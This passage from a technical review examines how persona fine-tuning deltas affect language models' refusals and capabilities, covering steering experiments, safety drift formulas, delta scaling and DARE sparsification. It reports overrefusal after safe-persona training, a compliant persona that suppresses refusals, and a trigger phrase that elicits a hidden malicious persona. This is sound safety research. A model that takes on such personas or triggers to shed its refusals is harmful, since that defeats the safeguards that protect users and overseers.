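| Qwen3-4B, with scenarios | 7.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 56.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, without scenarios | 24.1 | 13.5 | 6.7 | 30.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, without scenarios | 7.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 46.4 | 44.0 |

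With the full dataset, the safe role was 1 to 3 points less protective against attacks but answered 10 to 16 points more of the harmless prompts. For most products that would be a good tradeoff. Without the scenarios, the advantage on harmless prompts disappeared, so the persona's questionnaire answers were evidently not enough without examples of the character dealing helpfully with varied, ordinary situations.

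Both kinds of training probably caused a lot of overrefusal. After training, every version of the smaller model fully answered fewer than half of the safe prompts. Pang and colleagues did not include the original models in this comparison, but they describe them as already highly compliant with harmless requests.

Results were also mixed when the researchers forced each reply to begin with an enthusiastic agreement to help. On Qwen3-4B, the safe-role version gave harmful answers to 1.9 percent of requests, compared with 6.7 percent for the ordinary version. On Qwen2.5-3B, the safe-role version gave them to 28.6 percent, compared with 17.2 percent for the ordinary version and 22.5 percent for the original model, so the safe role made that model more vulnerable to this attack.

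A test on another model, LRC-4B, gives some idea of how much the role description does by itself. This base model, distilled from an instruct model, gave harmful answers to 37.2 percent of attacks. Adding the safe-role description to its prompt reduced this to 33.0 percent, while safe-role training reduced it to 18.8 percent. The training data included explicit refusals and the prompt did not, so part of the larger reduction may come from the refusals.

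The evidence that traits affect refusals is stronger than the evidence that a safe persona improves on plain refusal training. Baines and colleagues changed refusals with training text that described traits rather than refusal rules. In the experiments of Zhang and Pang and colleagues, every version of the data contained explicit refusals, and removing the persona often left the model refusing at least as many harmful requests. A fairer test would train versions with and without a persona until they complied with the same share of harmful requests, then compare how many harmless requests each refused.

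## Why a persona delta disturbs skills and refusals

There are three main explanations for why a persona delta can lower refusal rates and test scores. Persona and refusal may be linked inside the model, so that changing one affects the other. Any further training may change weights that safety training had set, whatever the persona. Or the delta may carry a conversational style along with the persona, and that style may cause some of the decline. All three could be true at once, but each would produce a different pattern of declines.

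The main evidence for the link comes from experiments that change a model's activations while it runs, and the evidence for drift comes from studies of fine-tuning in general. Only the work on shared style examined persona deltas.

### A link between persona and refusal

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. A direction in activation space is a pattern of change across that list. For example, subtracting the average activations for gloomy prompts from the average for cheerful ones gives a direction for cheerfulness. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes tends to make the reply more cheerful. This technique, called steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged.

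Personas and refusal both have directions of this kind. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that chat models can represent many characters but default to a helpful Assistant, which post-training cultivates. If refusing is partly a trait of the Assistant character, a model playing another character might refuse less.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered two instruct models towards a compliant persona and sorted the replies to 313 harmful requests into refusals, real compliance and incoherent or partial answers. They then removed the persona signal two layers after adding it and, as a control, removed a random direction at the same layer. The table gives percentages.

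| Model and condition | Refused | Complied | Incoherent or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, compliant persona | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, persona removed again | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random direction removed | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.0 | 5.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compliant persona | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
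| Qwen2.5-7B, persona removed again | 75.7 | 12.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random direction removed | 32.3 | 30.4 | 37.4 |

The compliant persona nearly eliminated Llama's refusals and halved Qwen's. The compliance and refusal directions are mostly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 for Llama and −0.28 for Qwen. If compliance were just refusal in reverse, so that adding one cancelled the other, the similarity would be near −1. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate: the model still computes that it should refuse, but its later layers don't turn that into a refusal.

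The experiments give stronger evidence that persona and refusal interact than they do for this account of where the interaction happens. The paper's best result, a recovery to 96.8 percent in Llama, came from removing the persona at the same layer where the researchers had added it, which mostly undoes the intervention. Removing it at an earlier layer could not have worked, because the persona signal wasn't there yet. The recoveries in the table are more informative, since the signal had already passed through two layers.

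Zhong and Li also didn't steer the models with a random direction at the same strength. More than half of the steered Llama's replies were incoherent or partial, so some of the lost refusals may come from the size of the disturbance rather than the persona.

Compliance is also an unusual persona because the prompts behind it included requests for plain facts without warnings, so it was already close to a request not to refuse. Freddy Krueger is not a compliant character, and his model may lose refusals for another reason, such as indifference to harm. The results also don't show that leaving the Assistant character weakens refusals, because the compliant and refusal directions were both almost unrelated to the Assistant direction.

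Other evidence also suggests that persona and refusal are separate but interact. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that strengthening refusal while weakening the persona blocked role-play attacks better than doing either alone.

None of these experiments used a persona delta, but a delta may well produce similar internal signals. Sun and colleagues compared activations in their personality-trained models with those in the original Llama prompted to adopt the same personality. On questionnaire items, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.90 at every layer. They suggest that the original model already represents these traits and that a delta mainly brings them out.

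Fine-tuning can also store a harmful persona without displacing the model's ordinary behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* trained models on 500 malicious replies to prompts that began with a trigger phrase and 500 benign replies to the same prompts without it. The malicious persona appeared strongly with the trigger and stayed close to its original level without it. The benign replies taught the models this separation, so an ordinary villain delta, trained without such examples, might not preserve good behaviour as well.

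If the link explains refusal costs, the costs should depend on the character, and a model that has stopped refusing should still contain much of its refusal training.

### Drift away from safety training

The drift explanation needs no connection between persona and refusal. Safety training sets the weights so that refusals are likely, and later training changes those weights to fit other data. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for the effect of one small step of supervised fine-tuning. In slightly simplified notation:

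ΔS ≈ η × average of Σ a(1 − a)(R + D)

The sum runs over the words of a reply. The average covers test prompts, the model's replies to them, and the training examples.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The average probability of an acceptable reply; for harmful test prompts, this can mean a refusal |
| ΔS | The change in S after the training step |
| η | The learning rate |
| a | The probability, given the words so far, that the reply will turn out acceptable |
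| R | The "rebound force", which depends on what the model already tends to write |
| D | The "driving force", which depends on the training data |

The factor a(1 − a) is small when the outcome is almost certain. It is about 0.02 when the model has a 98 percent chance of refusing and 0.25 when the chance is 50 percent. Other things equal, the chance of refusal therefore falls slowly at first and about 13 times faster by the time it reaches 50 percent.

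R and D are easiest to see in a simple case, where training on a word affects only that word's own score and safe and unsafe replies never share the next word:

R = −a Σ sᵢ² + (1 − a) Σ uᵢ²

D = Σ (sᵢ − uᵢ)pᵢ

Here sᵢ is the probability of word i among replies that end safely, uᵢ is its probability among replies that end unsafely, and pᵢ is its share in the training data. The sums of squares measure how concentrated the replies are on a few first words. Σ sᵢ² would be 1 if every refusal began with the same word, and 0.1 if refusals were spread evenly over ten first words.

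Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of refusing a request. Its refusals begin with "Sorry" 80 percent of the time and "Unfortunately" 20 percent, while its harmful replies begin equally often with "Sure" and "Here". Then R is −0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about −0.56. Now suppose a developer trains the model on role-play replies that never use any of these openings. D is zero, so the total is still −0.56. Although the data contain nothing harmful, refusals become less likely because making other openings more probable takes probability mostly from "Sorry".

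If 30 percent of the role-play replies began with "Sure", D would be −0.15 and refusals would fall faster. If the training data used all four openings in the same proportions as the model, D would be +0.56 and refusals would not change. R and D also cancel in the full formula when the training answers match what the model would already write. This fits Shi and colleagues' earlier finding that replaying a model's own answers protects its skills.

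In a real model, training on one prompt affects replies to others by different amounts. The full formula includes a measure of this influence, called a kernel, which is assumed to stay fairly stable during training. In the example, the role-play data would do little harm if the model treated role-play prompts and harmful requests very differently.

Huang and colleagues couldn't measure R and D directly in large models, so they tested the formula's qualitative predictions. They briefly instruction-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, then trained them to answer harmful prompts safely. When they then trained the models on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, safety fell again. It fell faster in models whose safety training had used narrower sets of replies, even among models at the same level of safety.

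Two instruct models that refuse equally often may therefore lose refusals at different speeds. This could be one reason Llama lost 22 points after full role-play fine-tuning and Gemma lost only 7, although nobody has compared how varied the two companies' refusal data were.

If drift is the cause, almost any persona should weaken refusals somewhat, and so should a control adapter. The effect can differ between characters because D depends on the training data, and a villain's replies may share more words with harmful answers. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly apply to the DPO stage that Maiya et al. and Baines et al. used.

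### Whether the harmful part can be separated

If part of a delta overwrites safety training, a developer could try to find and delete that part. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for ordinary fine-tuning in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They started with the weight changes that turn a pretrained model into an instruct model, and used singular value decomposition to split each change into directions ranked by size. If safety had its own small region of the weights, the largest of these directions would be a natural place to look for it.

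The researchers then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those top directions. The mathematics training improved mathematics more, and the harmful training made the model more harmful, than when they kept the part along random directions. Any change along the top directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

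In a more realistic test, they trained on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics problems and 20 percent harmful examples, then tried to remove the harmful part of the update. For Qwen2.5-3B, this training raised accuracy on GSM8K from 61 to 73 percent and the average harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing half of the directions lowered accuracy to 65 percent and harmfulness to 1.69, which erased two thirds of the gain in mathematics and a little over half of the increase in harm.

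Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how far the main directions of different updates overlapped. In the instruct models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the original instruction and refusal training in reverse. In models given only safety training, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety training, and the harmful update overlapped with it much less. If safety had its own region of the weights, the harmful update should have had the strongest overlap with safety training. No single layer gave a clean separation, and the results held when the safety training used DPO.

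Ponkshe and colleagues also found no separate safety region in activations, which is compatible with the existence of a refusal direction. They compared the main directions along which activations vary for harmful and harmless prompts. Two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different centres, and a refusal direction comes from the difference between the centres.

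Deleting everything in a villain delta that overlaps with safety training would probably remove some of the villain too. The experiment doesn't rule out finer methods, because it covered only directions taken from safety and instruction training, and mathematics is a different kind of skill from role-play. *Persona Cartography* provides the closest evidence from persona deltas. It shifted adapters along the direction that separated all of them from the original model, but the adapters lost their traits. Adding a separate safety vector instead doesn't require finding the harmful part of the delta.

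### A conversational style common to many deltas

Sun and colleagues' ten trait deltas have cosine similarities above 0.3, so they must share something besides personality. The researchers suggest they share conversational structures and ways of expressing emotion, which would also explain why subtracting a delta harmed ordinary conversation.

Adding several deltas together could increase the share of this common part. Suppose each delta is the sum of a shared part and its own trait part, and that all these parts are orthogonal. A cosine similarity of 0.3 between deltas then means that the shared part makes up 30 percent of each delta's squared length. If a developer adds five such deltas at the same scale, the shared part becomes five times as long, while the combined trait parts are only about 2.2 times as long as one of them because they point in different directions. The shared part then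 makes up 68 percent of the sum's squared length.

Combining traits should therefore weaken control over each trait and disproportionately amplify whatever the dialogues had in common. Sun and colleagues did find weaker control. The correlation between a delta's scale and the measured trait was above 0.9 with one delta, but averaged about 0.58 with five deltas added together.

The simple model fails for opposite poles of a trait. If high and low extraversion were exact opposites apart from the shared part, their deltas would have a cosine similarity of about −0.4, but Sun and colleagues report high similarities across all ten deltas. Their training on opposite traits evidently moved many weights in the same direction.

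In *Persona Cartography*, by contrast, every adapter that amplified a trait had a negative cosine similarity with the one that suppressed it. Both projects used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the difference probably comes from how they trained the deltas. Sun and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model everything about the example dialogues, including their style. Baines and colleagues used DPO on pairs of answers from the same teacher model. Style shared by the preferred and rejected answers largely cancels out, leaving mainly the difference in personality. When Baines and colleagues used other kinds of pairs, the main patterns of variation no longer placed opposite traits on opposite sides of the original model.

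A large shared part therefore results from the training method, and persona deltas need not have one. Whether it consists of conversational style is less certain. Training a control on neutral versions of the same dialogues would show how much of it remains without a target personality.

### The claim that reasoning is untouched

Sun and colleagues also argue that their deltas change personality "without disrupting general reasoning". They gave GSM8K mathematics problems to the original Llama and the personality-trained models, then compared activations at each layer. They found no significant differences on these problems, but on personality questions the activations diverged in the later layers.

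This shows that the models processed the mathematics problems in a similar way, but similar activations don't guarantee correct answers. Cosine similarity compares the overall pattern of thousands of numbers, and a small change in that pattern can change the next word. Small changes also add up over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes ten steps correctly about 90 percent of the time, but only about 74 percent of the time if its accuracy per step falls to 97 percent.

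Li and colleagues found that training on the same collection of dialogues changed mathematical accuracy, in a direction that depended on the trait. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 80.6 percent on GSM8K before training. After supervised fine-tuning on the ten personalities, scores ranged from 74.5 percent for low agreeableness to 87.3 percent for low neuroticism, with standard errors of about 1 point. Seven models scored higher than the original, while those for low agreeableness, low openness and high neuroticism scored lower.

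The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are more relevant because it is the same size as Sun and colleagues' Llama. Li and colleagues report that this model scored lower on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning than it did originally, with prompting, or after DPO. They tested the trained models with a short trait prompt, which may have caused part of the loss, and they used LoRA adapters on a slightly older Llama. We therefore can't predict from these results exactly how Sun and colleagues' deltas would score, but the results make it doubtful that reasoning is unaffected.

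### Which explanation fits which loss

The link between persona and refusal best explains the differences in refusal rates between characters. Zhao and colleagues trained every role with the same recipe, yet refusal rates ranged from 23.5 to 94 percent. A general loss of safety training could produce this range only if the characters' training data shifted refusals by very different amounts, and the most obvious difference in the data is the character.

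Zhao and colleagues also read some of the training answers that their selection method had flagged as harmful. Gaston's flagged answers were more abrasive and exaggerated than his others, while Stephen Hawking's showed less of his character. Playing Gaston more fully seems to make a model less safe, but playing Hawking more fully may help keep it safe. This suggests that distance from the original model is not all that matters, because if it were, playing either role more fully should do harm. The evidence covers only two characters, and the selection method used a prompt to ignore morality, which would favour abrasive answers.

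Measuring activations could separate the explanations more directly. When given a harmful request, the Freddy Krueger model should still produce a strong refusal signal if the persona is blocking refusals, but a weaker one if training has eroded them. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhong and Li made this comparison.

Drift better explains the smaller losses with ordinary, decent characters, because training on plain instructions can cause similar losses without any persona.

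Drift and shared style are a better explanation for capability loss than a link between capability and persona. The clearest evidence comes from *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, which compared two ways of training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on questions about subjects such as health and careers. Training on answers from an evil character made the models strongly misaligned but barely changed their MMLU scores. Training on incorrect advice without such a character lowered MMLU scores and caused almost no misalignment. Character and capability can therefore change largely independently.

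Huang and colleagues' formula can also describe capability loss if the acceptable reply is a correct answer in the right format instead of a refusal. Training data that contain only brief chat do nothing to maintain the model's tendency to write long solutions. KuaiRP's difficulty with multiple tool calls and the short answers that Shi and colleagues observed both appear to be learned from the form of the training data.

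Character still affects some capability scores, especially when the character would answer carelessly. All ten of Li and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter SFT models scored lower on MMLU than the original model, by 0.7 to 5.9 points. The low-conscientiousness model dropped the most, as one would expect if training caused a small loss in every model and a careless character increased that loss.

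## How the scale of the delta changes the costs

Raising the scale α strengthens a persona fairly steadily, but capability can stay almost unchanged over a wide range of α and then drop quite suddenly. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, capability scores stayed roughly level until the scales of all the added deltas summed to about 2, and losses became likely above that. Refusals may weaken at a lower scale, but there is much less evidence about them.

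The experiments that vary α concern persona deltas themselves. The evidence that a lower α protects refusals comes from fine-tuning in general.

### One delta from 0.1 to 2.0

Sun and colleagues added each of their ten trait deltas to Llama at 20 scales, which gave 200 models. The average AlpacaEval score did not differ notably between scales of 0.1 and 2.0. Doubling a delta of this kind does not seem to make the model noticeably worse at ordinary requests.

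Testing 200 models makes that result look stronger than it is. The researchers plotted the mean over the deltas at each scale, so if one of ten deltas lowered the score by 10 points and the others had no effect, the mean would fall by only 1 point. They also cite a method for estimating benchmark scores from a small subset of the questions, and if they used it, small losses would be hard to tell from noise. AlpacaEval consists largely of open-ended requests, which a model may still answer fluently after its arithmetic has gotten worse.

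The trait scores rose or fell with α as intended, but most of the change had happened by α = 1. Going beyond that moved agreeableness only about 0.2 points further in either direction, from 1.33 to a low of about 1.1 and from 4.69 to a high of about 4.9. The further change was small because the questionnaire's scale stops at 1 and 5.

The low-agreeableness model's writing kept changing after its questionnaire score had almost reached its limit, so a developer who tracked only the score would have missed most of the change. At α = 1, the model wrote in its introduction that it was interested only in people who could help it achieve its goals. At α = 2, it wrote "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game" and added that it would throw the reader away afterwards.

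Sun and colleagues did not test refusals at any scale, and a hostile self-introduction doesn't show that a model will help with a dangerous request. Still, lowering agreeableness increased compliance in *Persona Cartography*, so measuring refusals across scales would be most useful for the low-agreeableness delta.

Large scales can also change the length of replies abruptly. Baines and colleagues trained a low-conscientiousness adapter for a model trained only on text from before 1930, then asked the model how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit. Without the adapter, it gave about 150 words of advice. At α = 1 it gave about 50 words, and at α = 1.5 it wrote a long complaint about being disturbed. At α = 2 the whole reply was "by not going back." This result comes from one prompt on an unusual model, and a careless character might well answer that way.

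### Five deltas at once

Sun and colleagues also combined five deltas, one for each trait, using the same scale for every delta in a combination. Choosing the high or low pole of each trait gives 32 combinations. AlpacaEval scores fell once the five scales summed to more than 2.0.

They tried scales from 0.1 to 0.5 per delta, and only the 0.5 setting, which totals 2.5, is above that limit. The decline could have begun anywhere between a total of 2.0 and 2.5. They used scales of 0.4 or below for their personality tests.

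Combined deltas gave weaker control over traits than single deltas, with a correlation of about 0.58 between scale and trait. This may be partly because the combined deltas were tested only at scales from 0.1 to 0.4, while the single deltas ran from 0.1 to 2.0. The trait changes less over a shorter range, so the same scatter in the scores lowers the correlation more. If a linear relation gives a correlation of 0.95 over the longer range, the same line with the same scatter gives about 0.5 over the shorter one. Combined deltas may therefore control traits better than the 0.58 correlation suggests.

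Baines and colleagues found a similar limit in *Persona Cartography*. They added five adapters to Llama, again one per trait, but gave each a random scale. MMLU scores probably fell little up to a combined scale of around 2. Beyond that a loss was much more likely, but its size depended on which adapters were in the mixture, and the combined scale did not predict it very well.

The agreement on 2 is encouraging but may be partly a coincidence. The two groups trained their deltas differently, so a scale of 1 may not mean the same amount of change for both groups.

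### How far the weights move

A natural guess is that damage depends on how far the delta moves the weights. The length, or norm, of a delta is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose n deltas all have length L and scale α, and every pair has cosine similarity c. Together they move the weights by

d = αL√(n + n(n − 1)c)

For one delta, this is αL. For five deltas with c = 0.3, the square root is √11, or about 3.32. Setting L to 1 gives the distances in the table below. The fourth column applies the previous section's rough model of a shared part and separate trait parts.

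| Deltas added | Sum of scales | Distance moved | Distance along the shared part | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | Level |
| Five at 0.4 each | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.10 | No reported drop |
| Five at 0.5 each | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.37 | Lower |

Under these assumptions, total distance can't explain the results, because scores fell after a move of 1.66 units with five deltas but stayed level after a move of 2 units with one.

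The assumptions may be wrong, though. Sun and colleagues describe the similarities as "above 0.3", so the average could be higher. If it were 0.55, five deltas at 0.5 would also move the weights by 2 units, and at any higher average they would move the weights further than the single delta did. Distance could then explain the drop. The deltas may also have different lengths, in which case a few long ones would dominate the sum.

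The shared part offers another explanation. Write s for the shared part and tᵢ for the part belonging to trait i:

Σ αᵢφᵢ = (Σ αᵢ)s + Σ αᵢtᵢ

Movement along s depends only on the sum of the scales. One delta at 2.0 and five at 0.4 move equally far along it, and neither noticeably lowered the AlpacaEval score. Five deltas at 0.5 sum to 2.5, which is further along s than the single-delta sweep went. If the damage comes from the conversational style that the deltas share, the sum of the scales is the right quantity to limit, and the single-delta and five-delta results are consistent.

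Testing one delta at α = 2.5 would take little compute. If the AlpacaEval score stayed level, the shared part would be an unlikely cause of the drop, and something about mixing traits would be more likely.

This explanation fits *Persona Cartography* less well because its training method left much less shared style in the deltas. The sum of the scales is therefore a poor guide to how far the weights move. If the five adapters were unrelated (c = 0), putting a combined scale of 2 on one adapter would move the weights 2 units, but putting 0.4 on each would move them only 0.89 units. That may be one reason why MMLU was hard to predict from the sum. Plotting the scores against the length of the combined change would show whether distance predicts them better.

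A delta moves the weights as far at α = −1 as at α = 1, but the direction still matters. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, Baines and colleagues found that an inverted high-neuroticism adapter affected frustration much as a low-neuroticism adapter did. By contrast, subtracting Sun and colleagues' deltas seems to have harmed ordinary conversation at a distance where adding them appeared harmless. Their AlpacaEval sweep covered only positive scales, so its steady scores are not evidence about negative ones.

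### Larger models

In *Persona Cartography*, increasing the delta's scale lowered MMLU scores much less in larger models. The study tested several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, so the result doesn't depend on comparing models from different companies.

A larger model may tolerate more disturbance, perhaps because more of its weights contribute to each skill and errors in some of them matter less. Or the same α may be a weaker intervention in a larger model. If the trait also shifts less, a developer would have to raise α to get the same persona and would lose some of the advantage.

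Comparing MMLU losses at an equal change in trait would distinguish between these possibilities. Baines and colleagues ran both MMLU and a multiple-choice personality test on all six models, so their data should allow at least a rough comparison. The personality test is an imperfect measure of trait change because it measures how a model describes itself rather than how it behaves.

These MMLU scores don't cover written answers, and using a larger model doesn't remove errors that come from the persona. At full strength, Ibrahim and colleagues' warm version of Llama lost more accuracy on plain questions at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

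Trying higher scales on a larger model would be reasonable. Reusing a scale on a smaller model is riskier, because a combined scale of 2 that an 8-billion-parameter model tolerates may be too high for one with 2 or 4 billion parameters.

### Scales below 1

Developers sometimes average an instruct model with its fine-tuned version to recover lost abilities. This is the same as lowering α. If λ is the share given to the fine-tuned model, then

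(1 − λ)θ + λ(θ + φ) = θ − λθ + λθ + λφ = θ + λφ

Averaging the two models equally is therefore the same as adding the delta to the instruct model at α = 0.5. Giving the instruct model 80 percent of the weight corresponds to α = 0.2, so results for such averages also show the effect of changing the delta's scale.

Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning suggest that merging a safety-trained model with its fine-tuned version can protect refusals. Across three models, four tasks and two safety benchmarks, merging improved task performance while reducing the success rate of attacks by up to 30 percent. Of the four merging methods used, only plain averaging is identical to lowering α. None of the tasks was a persona, which may be harder to preserve because a villain, for example, might only seem rude at half strength.

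There is a reason to expect refusals to recover faster than the persona fades. Huang and colleagues' formula contains the factor a(1 − a), which makes a nearly certain refusal slow to weaken at first. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Zhao and colleagues' original Llama refused 98.5 percent of AdvBench, and their role-play models refused 74.8 percent on average at α = 1. Define the log-odds of refusal as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the refusal rate. They fall from 4.16 to 1.09 between the two models. If they fall in a straight line as α increases, each unit of α subtracts 3.07, which gives these rates:

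| α | Refusal rate, percent |
|---|---|
| 0 (measured) | 98.5 |
| 0.25 | 96.7 |
| 0.5 | 93.2 |
| 1 (measured) | 74.8 |
| 1.5 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 12.1 |

Adding half the delta (α = 0.5) would lower the refusal rate by about 5 points, less than a quarter of the drop from the full delta. If the persona changed in proportion to α, the developer would still get half of the persona change. Under the same assumption, scales above 1 look dangerous, because the model's refusals are by then uncertain enough for the rate to fall quickly.

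Only two rows of the table are measurements. A real model refuses some requests much more firmly than others, which would change the shape of the curve, and the curve for Freddy Krueger would presumably differ from the one for Queen Catherine. Zhao and colleagues still have all 95 fine-tuned models in principle, and could average each with the original at a few values of λ without further training.

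The averaging identity may also explain some small losses when Sun and colleagues transferred their deltas. They rebuilt the Korean and vision-language models by scaling the Korean or vision delta by 0.6 and the personality delta by 1.4. The Korean model then scored slightly lower than the unmodified one on a translated AlpacaEval, and the vision-language model lost a little on the image-understanding test MMBench. Neither loss changed much with the scale of the merge. A scale of 0.6 replaces 40 percent of the Korean model with the original Llama, so weakened Korean training could explain why the loss appears at every personality scale. Repeating the test with the Korean delta at full strength would show whether the personality delta contributed to the loss.

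Baines and colleagues instead interpolated between a pretrained model and its instruct version. Their adapters still changed the intended traits in a model only 25 percent of the way to the instruct version. Most refusal behaviour comes from the training between those two points, so a vivid persona in a merged model is not evidence that the model has kept its refusal behaviour.

### Comparing α between deltas

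A scale of α = 1 applies the full weight change produced by one training run, and the size of that change can differ between runs. A delta of length 1 at α = 2 moves the weights as far as a delta of length 4 at α = 0.5.

Such differences can arise within a single project. Sun and colleagues trained Llama with a learning rate of 0.000005 in batches of 64, and Qwen with a learning rate of 0.00001 in batches of 32. Three passes through 10,000 dialogues take about 470 updates for Llama and 940 for Qwen. With twice as many updates at twice the learning rate, the Qwen deltas could easily be longer. Llama's steady scores at α = 2 are therefore a poor guide to how Qwen would score at that scale. Llama's low learning rate may partly explain why its scores held steady, since doubling a short delta still makes only a small change.

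Some researchers avoid the problem by defining α as a distance. In a project on 134 trait adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both* describes adding

α × 0.81 × u

where u is a direction of length 1 and 0.81 is a reference length meant to match one adapter. But the reference left out a multiplier of 2 that the LoRA software applies. At α = 1 the change was only half the length of a real adapter, and it took α = 2 to match one. Anyone who read α = 1 as full strength would have been wrong by a factor of two.

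To prevent such mistakes, a report on a persona delta can give the length of the change actually added to the weights, after every LoRA multiplier, and divide it by the length of the original weights:

relative change = α‖φ‖ / ‖θ‖

The double bars mean length. The measure makes deltas comparable within the same model and, at least roughly, across models of different sizes. Listing the value for each layer also helps, because two deltas with the same total may concentrate their changes in different layers.

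Deltas of equal length don't necessarily produce equally strong personas, especially when the model already has the trait. For most decisions, it is best to compare losses in capability and refusal at the same measured change in the trait, and to report the relative change as well.

### Choosing a scale

The two main sweeps measured how α changes personality and capability, but a developer also needs refusals of harmful and harmless requests, all on the same models. A practical procedure is:

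1. Decide in advance how strong the trait must be and how much loss is acceptable on each test.
2. Make versions at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and go above 1 only if the persona is still too weak. Add a control adapter at the same relative change.
3. Run every test on every version with the same system prompt, chat template and reply limit.
4. Take the lowest scale that reaches the trait target, and check its costs against the limits.
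5. Test slightly higher and lower scales, then confirm the choice on new prompts.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In the personality interviews, Sun and colleagues told their models to imagine being a real person, but they don't mention giving that instruction for AlpacaEval. If the prompts differed, the trait scores and the capability scores were measured under different conditions. The Qwen3.5 project invalidated three of its runs by omitting a flag that turns off the model's reasoning mode, which is on by default.

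Here is an example with invented numbers. The trait score runs from 1 to 5, and the other columns are percentages.

| α | Trait | IFEval | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 75 | 96 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 75 | 96 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 74 | 94 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 | 73 | 89 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 71 | 80 | 3 |

Suppose the developer wants a trait score of at least 3.7 and will accept a loss of up to 3 points each on IFEval and on refusals of harmful requests. Only α = 0.5 qualifies. The IFEval limit alone would also allow α = 0.75, but at that scale the model loses 7 points on refusals. If the target trait score were 4.2, no scale would meet all the limits, and the developer would have to change the delta or its training.

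Even the choice of 0.5 is uncertain. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, a refusal rate near 95 percent has a standard error of about 1 point, so the true loss could be zero or 4 points rather than the measured 2. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt gives a more precise estimate than comparing their totals. Trying many scales on the same prompts also makes it likely that the best-scoring scale did well partly by chance, so the final check needs prompts that were not used to choose the scale.

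## Sparsifying the delta and lowering its rank

A developer who finds no acceptable scale can still change the delta without retraining it. Sparsification sets some of its entries to zero, and rank reduction keeps only the strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. Both can save storage by making a delta much smaller while preserving most of its effect, but the preserved effect may include weaker refusals as well as the persona.

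The experiments below on combined personality deltas and reduced-rank trait adapters study persona deltas directly. The other evidence comes mostly from deltas for mathematics, programming and instruction following, so it is about fine-tuning and merging in general.

### Dropping entries at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". It has two steps:

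1. Set each entry of the delta to zero with probability p, the drop rate.
2. Divide every surviving entry by 1 − p.

At p = 0.9, about one entry in ten remains, multiplied by ten. The developer then adds the result to the instruct model as usual.

The three-weight delta from the first section was 0.10, −0.20 and −0.08. If DARE at p = 0.5 happens to drop the second entry, the delta becomes 0.20, 0 and −0.16. The second weight returns to its value in the instruct model, and the other two move twice as far as they did in training.

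Setting an entry in the delta to zero returns the corresponding weight to its value before the delta was added. When Yu and colleagues instead deleted 10 percent of the weights themselves from WizardLM-13B, an instruction-following model, its AlpacaEval score fell from 67.2 to 8.6.

### Why the output stays the same on average

Each output of a layer is a sum over the layer's inputs. Write cⱼ for the contribution that the delta makes through input j, which is the delta's entry multiplied by the input. Without sparsification, the delta adds S = Σ cⱼ to the output. DARE changes this to

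Ŝ = Σ bⱼcⱼ / (1 − p)

where bⱼ is 1 if the entry survives and 0 if it doesn't. The average value of bⱼ is 1 − p, which cancels the division:

E[Ŝ] = Σ (1 − p)cⱼ / (1 − p) = S

The variance of bⱼ is p(1 − p). Since DARE drops each entry independently, the variances add:

Var(Ŝ) = Σ p(1 − p)cⱼ² / (1 − p)² = p/(1 − p) × Σ cⱼ²

Yu and colleagues used the first result to explain why DARE works. Deng, Zhao and colleagues argued in *DARE the Extreme* (2024) that an unchanged average is not enough, because a developer drops the entries only once, so the random errors stay in the model and don't average out over many requests.

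Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and each contributes 0.001 in magnitude to an output. If the contributions all have the same sign, they total 4.096. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.064 in magnitude. The noise from DARE is the same in both cases, so it is much larger relative to the total in the second.

| Drop rate | Noise (standard deviation) | Noise relative to the signal, same signs | Noise relative to the typical signal, random signs |
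|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 1.6% | About equal |
| 0.9 | 0.192 | 4.7% | 3 times as large |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 15.5% | 10 times as large |

Real layers presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. Deng and colleagues also proved a limit on the error. For drop rates above 0.5, the following holds with probability of at least 1 − γ:

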